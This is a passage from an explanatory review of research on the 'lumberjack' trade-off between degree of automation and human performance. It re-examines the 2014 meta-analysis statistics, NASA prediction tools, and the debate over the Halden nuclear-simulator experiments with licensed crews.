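Onnasch then ranked the conditions within each experiment, and Wickens and Manzey checked the rankings. Manual work always got rank 0, the least automated system rank 1, and so on. None of the 18 experiments compared a higher level of automation at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one, so the team never had to rank a pair that the rules for degree of automation cannot order.

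The outcomes were harder to compare because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, which a meta-analysis would normally average. The team therefore ranked the conditions by performance as well, giving conditions the same rank unless they differed significantly. Where an experiment had several measures of the same thing, the team merged them into one ranking.

Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Suppose nurses try three hospital systems, ranked 1, 2 and 3 by degree of automation. They perform significantly better with the most automated system than with either of the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. The most automated system gets performance rank 3, and the other two share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5.

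Three systems make three pairs. In two of the pairs the more automated system has the better performance, and in the remaining pair performance ties. No pair goes the wrong way. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, with a correction for ties:

tau = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 2 / √6 = 0.816

Under the root, 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in performance. The same arithmetic gives a score for any other result:

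| Result with three degrees of automation | Performance ranks | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Each step up is significantly better | 1, 2, 3 | +1 |
| Only the highest degree is better | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | +0.816 |
| Only the lowest degree is worse | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | +0.816 |
| The middle degree is best and the others tie | 1.5, 3, 1.5 | 0 |
| No significant differences | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

A designer can tell from a score of 0.816 that performance rises somewhere on the scale, but not whether the rise comes at the top or the bottom. The score also doesn't measure the size of a difference, since a gain of one second and a gain of one minute produce the same ranks if both are significant. In an experiment with two conditions, the score has to be −1, 0 or +1.

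A score of 0 is the hardest to interpret. The team entered 0 when all the conditions tied, because the formula then divides zero by zero. But conditions tie whenever the experimenter finds no significant difference, which can happen because automation has no effect or because the experiment had too few people to detect one. Suppose more automation worsens failure performance by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. An experimenter who compares two groups of 14, the size Manzey and colleagues used, will get a significant result only about one time in four. The rest of the experiments will score 0, just as they would if automation did no harm. With 100 people in each group, about 94 percent of experiments would detect the same effect.

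If the lumberjack model is right, these false zeros pull the averages towards zero and make the effects look less consistent than they are. Onnasch's team warned that they might therefore have underestimated the trends. Researchers can't tell from the scores how many of the zeros are false. They would need the original data to calculate effect sizes or Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none.

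An experiment in which the middle degree of automation works best also gets a tau of 0. Tau measures steady rises and falls, so it is a poor test of whether performance peaks in the middle. Yet the team used their results to cast doubt on the advice that medium automation is best, which Endsley and Kiris had favoured.

Ranking manual work as 0 causes a different problem, because it mixes the effect of having automation with the effect of having more of it. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues has a situation awareness score of −0.707. The team counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. When the diagnosis was wrong, the manual group did best and the three automated groups tied, which gives a score of exactly −0.707 across four conditions. The score therefore probably comes from that result. If so, it went into the average as evidence that more automation harms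 situation awareness, although results did not differ among the three degrees of automation.

### The averages and what survives a check

The team averaged the scores for each outcome across experiments, weighting every experiment equally regardless of size. They tested each average with a one-tailed t test, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce an average at least that far from zero in the predicted direction. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

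The paper lists every experiment's score, so the tests are easy to repeat. The last column below was newly calculated from those scores and is not a published correction.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | under 0.001 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 0.04 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
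| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

Recalculating the averages and t values gives the printed figures, so the errors are in the p-values. The p-value for workload is clearly wrong, because a t value of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, which is far from significant. The workload average also combines conflicting results, as workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four. The result for performance on a second task, an indirect measure of workload, is slightly stronger, although five of the eight experiments that measured it scored 0.

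The p-value for situation awareness is 0.0503 before rounding, just above the 0.05 threshold. If the doubtful −0.707 is replaced with 0, the average weakens to −0.23 and the p-value rises to about 0.09. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls the effect weak though significant, and adds that the link between situation awareness and degree of automation need not be causal.

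The critical values the table lists for t match a 10 percent significance threshold rather than the usual 5 percent. The results for routine and return-to-manual performance are also significant at 5 percent, so the mistake doesn't change those two conclusions.

The evidence for a benefit to routine performance is solid. Twelve of the 16 experiments had results in the predicted direction, and only one had a result in the opposite direction. The evidence for harm to return-to-manual performance is much weaker. Five of the nine scores are negative, two are zero, one is barely above zero and one is clearly positive. A one-tailed test is defensible because the lumberjack model had predicted the direction, but a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

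Comparing the two outcomes within each experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence. Eight experiments have scores for both routine and return-to-manual performance. The routine score is higher in seven of them, and both scores are zero in the eighth. If automation affected both outcomes in the same way, the routine score would be higher in all seven untied experiments less than one time in a hundred. This is good evidence that the benefits of more automation don't carry over when people return to manual control. It's weaker evidence that they then perform worse than people who had less automation, because the routine score would also be higher if return-to-manual performance didn't change with the level of automation. The lumberjack model predicts a positive routine score and a negative return-to-manual score, and only four of the eight experiments have both.

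Onnasch's team wrote that the results "fairly conclusively confirm the lumberjack hypothesis", which is too strong for the part about performance when automation fails. They also thought each step up in automation seems to add to the risk, but their scores can't show this because a single jump in risk at the top of the scale looks the same as a single jump at the bottom. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in 2018 that they had "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about degree of automation. They did not specify the questions, but the treatment of zeros and of manual work would justify some.

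### Does the trouble start when machines recommend actions?

The team also checked whether practice time, the number of tasks, the participants' experience or the quality of the displays explained why some experiments showed the trade-off more strongly than others. None made a visible difference, but with 18 experiments the team could have detected only large effects.

The 2014 meta-analysis found one apparent dividing line, between automation that helps people analyse information and automation that helps them select an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this line, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, both much stronger than the averages for all the experiments. The researchers' explanation was that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given, so operators keep track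 of the system when they choose the actions but not when they only receive recommendations.

If correct, this is the paper's most useful finding for designers. It would mean that a hospital could automate diagnosis with little risk but should be careful about automating the choice of treatment.

The printed scores for routine performance in those six experiments average +0.74, which supports the team's claim slightly more than the +0.68 they gave. The return-to-manual figure is a bigger problem. Only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group, have a return-to-manual score, and those scores (−0.816 and −1) average −0.908.

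Neither experiment shows that difficulty returning to manual work begins where the team placed the boundary, between automation that diagnoses and automation that recommends actions. The −0.816 comes from the experiment with four groups of 14. In that experiment, the recommendation group returned to manual work as well as the diagnosis group did. Only the implementation group had difficulty, so the drop came between recommending actions and carrying them out.

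The −1 comes from an experiment on sleep loss with 32 engineering students and the same simulated life-support system. Half of them had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also carried out repairs. Each student worked one session during the day and another starting at 4 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Students with the more automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work at night than during the day, while students with the simpler aid did not. The p-values were borderline, at 0.05 on one measure and just under 0.09 on the other. No student had an aid that only recommended actions, so the experiment can't show whether recommending repairs or carrying them out caused the trouble.

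Without these two experiments, the other seven return-to-manual scores in the meta-analysis average −0.17 (p ≈ 0.14). Much of the evidence that more automation harms people's ability to take over therefore comes from one research group using one simulated task.

The dividing line has better support from experiments on wrong advice, which the team did not count as return-to-manual performance. Manzey and colleagues describe two such experiments. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported in 2007 that wrong advice harmed command-and-control decisions most when the aid recommended one specific option, and less when it gave information or weaker help with the decision. Sarter and Schroeder found in 2001 that inaccurate information about icing harmed pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended a response. But Manzey's own two experiments showed no such difference. Students followed a wrong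 diagnosis about equally often regardless of what the aid did next. In the sleep experiment, seven of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. The degree of automation again had no effect.

The results may differ because the aids went wrong in different ways. In Manzey's experiments, all the aids gave the same wrong diagnosis. In Rovira's, the more automated aids were wrong about the decision, so people who relied on them had less to work out for themselves. If so, a designer needs to know which of the machine's outputs is likely to be wrong, as well as how many stages it automates.

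Onnasch's team advised keeping operators at least partly involved in both selecting and carrying out actions if return-to-manual performance is a serious concern. The four-group experiment suggests that carrying out the actions may be enough. In that case, a nurse who follows the machine's recommendations but sets the pump by hand would keep the skill that the implementation group lost.

### Building the pattern into design tools

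The meta-analysis covers finished experiments, but in 2017 Angelia Sebok and Wickens described three software tools they had built with NASA funding to forecast how people will perform with a proposed system.

The tools share a model of how people notice unexpected events. It estimates the chance that someone will spot a change on a display from how much the change stands out, how likely the person thinks it is, how much effort it takes to look there, and how much the information is worth. It also accounts for workload and how far the change is from where the person is looking. In this model, more automation makes operators worse at handling failures because they look at the display less often. They have little reason to look when the machine controls something smoothly, and they don't expect a failure if they have never seen it fail. As a result, they notice the failure late or not at all.

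Their first tool evaluates the flight management systems that airline pilots use to plan and fly a route. A designer enters the layout of the displays and controls, and the tool flags likely problems, such as a mode change that pilots may overlook. Five raters validated it on three designs: a commercial system with known faults, a newer one meant to fix some of them, and one that human factors specialists had designed to be easier to understand. The tool ranked them in that order, as expected. This shows that its ranking matches expert opinion, but no pilot had to deal with a failure, and the designs didn't form a scale of increasing automation.

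A more relevant test involved a tool for robotic arms like the one on the International Space Station. In the validation experiment, 36 trained participants moved a simulated arm around obstacles. Some steered it manually, some followed a guidance line on the display, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh, Wickens explains, it had the wrong coordinates and led the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

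More automation improved routine speed and accuracy. After the automation failed, people who had used the guidance line did about as well as people who had worked manually, while people who had supervised the autopilot did much worse. These results fit the lumberjack model and the idea that help in understanding a situation is fairly safe. They don't show whether selecting actions or carrying them out is riskier to automate, because the autopilot did both.

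The tool's predictions of failure performance correlated with the results at 0.97, but there were only three conditions. By a standard test, three unrelated pairs of numbers would have a positive correlation at least that strong about one time in 13.

The third tool predicts how long astronauts will take to detect and repair a fault while they are busy with another task. In the experiment used to check it, people operated the robotic arm while monitoring the same simulated life-support system that Manzey's group used. An automated aid helped them diagnose and repair faults until, at the end, it unexpectedly gave no help. Sebok and Wickens compared predicted and actual times in four conditions, with or without the aid and with a higher or lower workload from the arm. The correlations were 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for repairing it.

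A high correlation means that the tool predicted longer times for the slower conditions, roughly in proportion, but not that the predicted times were accurate. A tool that predicted twice the actual time in every condition would have a perfect correlation, yet that error would matter to an astronaut whose oxygen supply was falling. Much of the variation may also come from whether the aid was present at all, an effect that almost any model would predict correctly.

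These are still real forecasts, and they answer part of the complaint that nobody can use the models to predict performance. But degree of automation is only one of four factors in the third tool's account of failures, along with how reliable the automation is, how noticeable the failure is, and whether the aid gives wrong advice or none. Wickens's own tools therefore support both Endsley's view that a designer needs to know more than the level and Wickens's claim that the level is worth knowing.

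### Later experiments and meta-analyses

Later work confirms parts of the pattern, but little of it tests the whole pattern. In his 2021 talk, Wickens described experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people who had some experience of air traffic control. An automated aid advised them how to keep aircraft apart, and its advice was right until it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. While the aid was right, participants resolved more conflicts with it than without it, but they did markedly worse when it first failed. Half of the participants also had a display of the aircraft's heights, which let them check the advice, and their performance fell much less at the first failure.

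So better displays can probably reduce the harm from a failure. But the experiments didn't include failures of a less automated aid, so they don't show whether the harm grows with the degree of automation. Wickens acknowledged this and said the full experiment remained to be done.

*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar result. People detecting conflicts between aircraft were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The experiment varied the aid's reliability and tested whether people used it as an adviser or let it trigger their responses. Like most of the clearer evidence, it compares having an aid with having none.

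Two smaller experiments that did vary the degree of automation had different results. In a graduate thesis designed around the lumberjack model, participants worked at three degrees of automation, with automation that either was reliable or failed. Degree and reliability both affected performance, but they did not interact. The lumberjack model predicts an interaction, because more automation should help when it is reliable and hurt when it fails. The other experiment studied automation whose level operators could change, and its results were closer to the model's predictions. Manual work produced worse results than automation in normal conditions but better results when the automation failed. Letting operators set the level brought routine performance close to that of full automation, but they handled faults no better than with a fixed medium level.

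Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) shows how a pooled score can hide such complications. The experiment covered a range of intermediate levels of automation in a task that changed while people worked on it. The meta-analysis gave it a return-to-manual score of +0.025, which looks like no effect, but Manzey and colleagues report that Endsley and Kaber did find problems, particularly with aids that helped to carry out actions. Situation awareness and workload also both rose as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack model. The workload result suggests that working with the automation can itself be demanding, which the model's predicted drop in workload leaves out.

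Newer meta-analyses have studied related questions but have not repeated the 2014 comparison of degrees of automation. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. They did so because earlier studies disagreed about how this affects drivers' workload, although the 2014 paper had reported that automation reduces it. Partial automation is only one level on the driving automation scale, so results for those cars would not show how workload changes from one degree to the next.

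*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and finds a moderate positive link between situation awareness and task performance. The lumberjack model depends on this link, but also on the claim that more automation reduces awareness. The best pooled estimate of that effect is still the 2014 average of −0.29.

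## Tests with professional operators in realistic simulators

Most participants in the pooled experiments were students. Professional operators know their plant or aircraft far better, often work in crews and have practised for emergencies, so they might cope with a failure that a student could not. They might also rely more on automation that has worked well for years. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that evidence from professionals gives the lumberjack predictions little support, starting with the meta-analysis's own data.

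### Four experiments without students

Four of the 18 pooled experiments had participants who were not students. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had military personnel plan routes for uncrewed aircraft, which was not their speciality. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) gave active-duty personnel an imagined future job supervising several such aircraft, which overlapped with what they knew. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots with an aid for dealing with icing. Jamieson and Skraaning put their scores side by side:

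| Experiment | Participants | Simulator | Routine performance | Return to manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | Military, outside their speciality | Commercial | −0.816 | no score | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Military, partly within it | Laboratory | 0 | no score | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | Medium fidelity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
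| Sarter and Schroeder | Airline pilots | Full-scope | +1 | no score | no score |

The scores are Kendall's taus, and a 0 usually means the experimenters found no significant difference. A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole cockpit or plant.

The four routine scores average about +0.05. The other 12 experiments with a routine score average about +0.66, compared with +0.51 for all 16. Jamieson and Skraaning had correctly guessed that removing these four experiments would make the predictions look better for student tasks.

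The gap is probably not due to chance alone. Of the 1,820 ways to pick four of the 16 experiments, only 52, about 3 percent, give an average of +0.05 or lower. But the gap depends heavily on Calhoun's experiment. The other three average +0.33, and about 11 percent of the possible sets of three have an average that low.

There are reasons to give that experiment little weight. It had only six participants, none of them experts in the task. Its tau of −0.816 also requires at least one significant difference, but when Endsley re-examined the experiment in 2024, she described slower performance with more automation as a trend (p = 0.16) that appeared when the automation was unreliable. She and the meta-analysts may have been referring to different measures. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, this score, the most damaging in the table, is doubtful.

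Only the controllers and the pilots were doing something close to their own jobs. The controllers scored 0 for routine performance and the pilots scored +1. Their average of +0.5 is almost exactly the average for all 16 experiments. The controllers' 0 is debatable, because Endsley reports that they did significantly better with the aid than without it in normal conditions (p = 0.01). These results are therefore not good evidence that professionals differ from students in routine performance.

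The four experiments provide hardly any evidence about performance when automation fails. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's has a return-to-manual score, one of nine in the meta-analysis. Onnasch's team found no sign that expertise affected the trade-off, but one score was too few to show such an effect on failure performance. That score is 0, although the 20 controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand (p = 0.14). They also always used the unreliable aid last, when they had the most practice.

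The table omits the clearest result on failures because the meta-analysts did not count responses to wrong advice as return-to-manual performance. Sarter and Schroeder tested professional pilots in a full-scope simulator. The more automated aid helped the pilots more when it was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, as the lumberjack model predicts. This is one experiment, but leaving its cell under "return to manual" blank is misleading.

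### Automated procedures and an automated plant

Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of their slides, describes four Halden studies. Other researchers led the original work, and Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data years later. One study, from 1998, was about classifying realistic work by level of automation, and the other three provide evidence about performance.

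Two of these concerned operating procedures, which are step-by-step instructions for control-room operators on what to check, what reading to expect and what to do if the reading is wrong. A computerised procedure system can display the steps, check the readings and, in its more automated versions, send commands to the plant.

The researchers ran the first procedure experiment around 2001 on a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2,10) = 6.80, p = 0.014. F compares the differences between conditions with the variation they don't explain. The 2 in brackets is one less than the number of conditions, and the 10, which depends on the amount of data, fits an experiment in which just six people each worked under all three conditions. Degree of automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation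 awareness or workload.

Six people are too few to show that an effect is absent. The project's report on the experiment concluded that "more sensitive and valid measures" were needed. The participants also worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. They may not have been professional operators. One slide describes them as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, but a table later in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. If the first description is right, the experiment belongs with the laboratory studies, which often find that automation improves routine performance without a measurable loss after it fails.

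Jamieson and Skraaning also raise an explanation from the lumberjack model itself. If the harm from failures rises only near the top of the scale, the procedure system may not have been automated enough to show it. But almost any null result could be explained this way unless the model's defenders specify beforehand where the rise begins.

The study that followed at Halden in 2009 used extensive automation. It took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power and did the basic monitoring while everything was normal. The operators stepped in to support it when something failed. None of them was used to automation that ran the whole plant, and the researchers expected some of them to be "out of the loop", with no clear idea of what the plant was doing.

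To find such moments, a process expert first pressed buttons to mark when a crew seemed to lose track and when it recovered. The researchers combined these marks with measures of situation awareness and task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews, and looked for unusually bad results. Specialists then filtered the candidates, leaving 17 cases (about 12 percent) in which operators had probably lost track and 127 in which they had not. After the specialists examined the 17 in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance were absent.

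This is evidence against the unqualified warning that operators will lose track of what a plant is doing once a machine runs it. It is much weaker evidence against the lumberjack model, which compares degrees of automation, because the search covered only highly automated operation. Operators of a less automated plant might have lost track in 5 percent of cases, or in 20. The researchers also varied the transparency of the automation, the overview displays, the staffing and the complexity of the scenarios, and some of those conditions may have helped the operators keep up.

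### The experiment with licensed crews

The second procedure experiment was the one published in a journal, and it started the exchange of 2020. Halden researchers ran it in 2002 without intending to test the lumberjack model. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used its data to test the model because, unlike the laboratory studies, the experiment had licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

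Eight three-person crews each worked at four degrees of procedure automation, one of them manual. At each degree they went through a scenario with three phases. In the first, they spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve closed again. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut it off with a separate block valve. In the second phase, there was a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump. The relief system helped to keep the plant safe during the disturbance, but the stuck valve could let coolant escape. In the third phase, the reactor shut down automatically and the same valve caused trouble again. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances, and the researchers randomly assigned these versions to the degrees of automation.

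Response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between degrees of automation. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. However, the operators' ratings showed poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulties from being out of the loop as automation increased.

The sizes of these effects matter for what came later, and the slides make one of them look larger than it is. Partial eta-squared is a common measure of effect size. It is the variation due to the conditions, divided by that variation plus the unexplained variation. One can calculate it from an F value and the two numbers in brackets:

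partial eta-squared = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 8.04 / 71.04 ≈ 0.11

That is the result for situation awareness. The same formula reproduces the published effect sizes for both sets of ratings, but not the 0.30 that the slides print beside the F value for awareness:

| Measure | F(3,63) | Effect size in the slides | Recalculated | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Better |
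| Rated cooperation with the automation | 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Rated out-of-the-loop difficulties | 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Worse |

According to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 commentary, the 0.30 comes from a linear contrast, a separate test of whether scores rise in a straight line from one degree to the next. The straight-line rise is only part of the difference between the four degrees, so it can't explain more of the same variation than the whole difference does. The 0.30 and the 0.11 must therefore be shares of different totals, and it is wrong to compare the 0.30 with the effect sizes for the ratings.

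The linear trend was significant (p = 0.01), and testing for one is reasonable because the model predicts a steady trend. The overall test was borderline. The slides give its p-value as 0.05, but an F of 2.68 corresponds to about 0.054.

The 63 in the brackets is the figure for 22 people tested at four degrees each, so the analysis apparently treated members of the same crew as independent cases. People who sit in the same control room and talk through the same emergency are likely to form similar views of it, so the 22 provide less information than 22 strangers would. This makes the borderline result weaker still. The ratings have the same problem, but their result was much less borderline.

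### Objections and replies

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the attempt to test professionals but denied that it was a proper test. One of their objections, that a valve had failed rather than the automation, depends on how automation failure is defined. The other four concern measurement and statistics. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five in *The Harder They Fall* and kept their sceptical conclusions. They returned to several of the objections in their 2024 rejoinder, after Endsley and Loft had joined the dispute.

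The sharpest disagreement was over situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been to the way it developed, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). They scored well if they agreed with judgements specialists had made in advance. Wickens and colleagues objected that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that the position of a relief valve is vital and still not know that the valve is open. They wanted a measure of whether operators knew the current readings as the failure unfolded. Endsley added that the crew may have worked out what happened by the end of a scenario, in which case the questionnaire would miss any earlier confusion.

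Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve came up in every phase, so operators had to keep it in mind throughout rather than recall it afterwards as an isolated event. They also pointed out that no awareness measure has been properly validated for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included indirect measures, such as whether people followed wrong advice.

The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't validate the questionnaire. Following wrong advice at least shows that an operator failed to notice an error, whereas a low rating for a reading might only show that the operator disagreed with the specialists. Halden researchers designed the questionnaire as a cheaper successor to an eye-tracking measure, which had correlated with an established awareness test in two studies. Those correlations are evidence about the eye-tracking measure and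 give the questionnaire only limited support.

Loft sided with Wickens here, but with some sympathy for the other side. He wrote that researchers disagree about what situation awareness is. Some define it as knowledge a person can report, and measure it by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions. Others think it includes knowing where to look, and ask their questions while the displays are still visible. The Halden questionnaire followed neither approach. He also accepted that operators and trainers dislike interruptions to a realistic exercise, which leaves experimenters with few good choices.

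Endsley also argued that a real gain in awareness would do little to undermine the model. Her explanation was that automation can free people's attention, so they take in more, but that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for their attention. She thought the crews had no competing tasks. The rejoinder denies this, saying the operators were watching for new deviations while diagnosing several problems at once. Whoever is right about the workload, if awareness rises with automation in some jobs and falls in others, as Endsley's explanation implies, then the lumberjack prediction about awareness needs a condition attached, and a designer has to know which sort of job is at hand before using it.

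The researchers also disagreed about the operators' ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought it odd to ask licensed operators about the very problems the model describes and then give their answers little weight because the performance measures showed no effect. Loft agreed. Experts learn to judge when a job is about to become too much for them, and they change how they work to prevent it. Their unease about a system could therefore be an early sign of a danger that performance in a few scenarios does not reveal.

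Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about how people feel about automation. They suggested that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the system, a dislike of automation or an unconscious wish to please the experimenters, and argued that researchers who trusted opinions blindly would have no reason to run experiments. Unfamiliarity is a serious possibility, because the most automated version was presumably also the furthest from what the crews were used to. But other measures in this debate also rely on opinions. The meta-analysis measured workload by asking people how hard they had worked, and the awareness score that Jamieson and Skraaning rely on comes from ratings the operators gave afterwards. Calculated the same way, the effects on the two sets of ratings they play down are about two and four times as large as the effect on awareness that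 they stress.

The number of crews also affects an experiment's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a more automated procedure slows crews down by half the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's times with the two versions. A standard test with eight crews would detect this only about 23 percent of the time. It would miss even a slowdown of a full standard deviation about one time in three. Wickens and colleagues argued that researchers must show they could have found an effect before they draw conclusions from its absence.

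Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, but they objected to calculating it from the observed results, which many statisticians also advise against. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series and repeated the analysis. They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, and degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

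This is their best answer to any of the objections, and Endsley overlooked it when she repeated the charge in 2024. But power always refers to an effect of some assumed size, so a power of 0.94 makes it unlikely that they missed an effect that large, though they could still have missed smaller ones. Extra scenarios also can't make up for the design's loss of surprise, since each crew met a stuck relief valve in all four. Endsley doubted that it surprised anyone after the first, and Loft noted that people usually handle later failures better than the first one. The rejoinder answers that the crews never settled into a routine. Some found the block valve, some tried less useful remedies, some never solved the problem, and some who had solved it once were slow to do so again.

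That shows the task stayed difficult, but not that it stayed unexpected. Comparing only the first scenario each crew faced would settle this, but with eight crews and four degrees of automation, that leaves about two crews per degree. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation effect on first failures, an experimenter would need about 64 crews at each of two degrees, or 384 licensed operators at three per crew. If each crew worked at both degrees and every failure counted, 34 crews would be enough, but that is still more than four times as many as took part at Halden.

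The fourth objection is that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and Wickens and colleagues quote Jamieson and Skraaning as saying so. The lumberjack model describes a trade-off, so a full test must measure both sides. Yet Jamieson and Skraaning give this experiment a 0 for routine performance in the tables in their 2018 commentary and their slides, and the commentary uses that score as evidence that the routine benefit disappears in complex work. If there was no routine measure, that cell should be blank.

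The model's prediction about failures can be tested without measuring routine performance. But without that measure, we can't rule out that the four versions were too alike in practice to affect performance in either direction. If more automated procedures had clearly speeded up the routine test of the valves, that would have shown that the automation changed how the crews worked, and the lack of any harm in the emergency would have been more convincing. The half-hour test of the relief system would have been a natural place to measure this.

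Wickens and colleagues concluded that whether the model applies to complex real work is still an open question, and they asked others to run more studies of this kind. This position is more cautious than the one three of them had taken in the 2014 meta-analysis, and than Jamieson and Skraaning's statement that their results "fail to provide any support for the lumberjack model".

### How to weigh evidence for no effect

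A p-value of 0.78, like a zero in the meta-analysis, doesn't show whether there was no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one. Loft proposed that researchers use Bayes factors instead, both in new experiments and in reanalyses of existing studies of experts.

A Bayes factor is a ratio:

Bayes factor = (probability of the results if there is no effect) / (probability of the results if there is an effect)

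Here, a Bayes factor of 10 means that the results were ten times as likely if automation makes no difference as if it does. A value of 1 favours neither view, and values below 1 favour an effect. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong.

As a made-up example of what this would add, suppose eight crews take on average 2 seconds longer to deal with a stuck valve when their procedures are more automated, and the standard error, the likely margin of error in that average, is 10 seconds. If the lumberjack model had predicted a delay of 20 seconds, and errors follow the usual bell curve, the Bayes factor is about 5 in favour of no effect, which is useful but far from decisive. With 32 crews the standard error would be about 5 seconds, and the same 2-second average would give a factor of about 600. Neither experiment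 would find a significant difference, and both would score 0 in the meta-analysis, but only the larger one would be strong evidence against the prediction.

If the model had instead predicted a delay of 5 seconds, the Bayes factor with eight crews would be 1.03, so the experiment would provide almost no evidence either way. The result depends on the effect size researchers expect, and they usually enter a range of sizes weighted by probability. Jamieson and Skraaning were wary of the proposal largely for this reason. They feared that subjective starting assumptions would lead to ambiguous results and that the field might replace one broken method with another.

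The worry is reasonable, and it is more serious here because neither the lumberjack model nor the meta-analysis supplies an effect size to enter. Researchers could address it by publishing the Bayes factor for several effect sizes, including the smallest that would matter to plant safety. Readers who disagree about what the model predicts could then each find the result for the effect size they expect. This would also help test Jamieson and Skraaning's suspicion that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Counting significant and non-significant results can't test that suspicion because the count doesn't measure how large the effects are.

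The calculation for the Halden experiment would need only the existing data. Loft also warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few studies of experts, and a better statistic would not solve that problem.

### Where the nuclear research went next

The Halden group has continued to test licensed operators, but to answer different questions. In 2021 Skraaning and Jamieson published experiments on transparency that used the same setting and comparable methods. The article won an award from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, and they later remarked on how differently their colleagues had received it.

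By 2024 the group was studying how operators respond when a fault elsewhere in the plant misleads the automation or triggers the wrong function. The researchers wanted to use realistic simulators to test whether such failures cause operators any difficulty and, if so, to look for remedies.

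## Accident reports and the meaning of automation failure

The licensed crews at Halden faced a fault in which a relief valve stuck open. Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve was part of the plant, and that the computerised procedure system, the automation whose degree the experimenters varied, kept working. They wrote that in a proper test of the lumberjack model, the procedure system would suddenly become unavailable, suggest wrong steps, or give operators no information about a critical state of the relief system.

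The distinction matters because automation that helps people manage a fault ought to improve their response to it. Suppose a patient's lung collapses in a hospital where a machine diagnoses and recommends treatment. As long as the machine works, doctors there should do at least as well as doctors without one. The lumberjack model predicts worse performance only if the machine breaks down or misdiagnoses the patient. Wickens and colleagues thought more automation might even have helped the Halden crews with the valve. If so, the fact that more automation didn't harm the crews' performance isn't evidence about what happens when automation fails.

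The Halden case is harder to interpret than the hospital one, though. Skraaning and Jamieson explain that the procedure system could not continue to its next step because the stuck valve left a precondition unmet. Crews who had left the steps to the machine then had to solve the problem themselves, something like a return to manual work. But their automated procedures also helped them in the emergency that followed. More automation may therefore have hurt them in one way and helped them in another. If the two effects were about equal, response times would differ little between degrees of automation, and the experimenters found no significant difference.

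Endsley agreed with Wickens and colleagues on their other four objections but rejected this one. She thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures.

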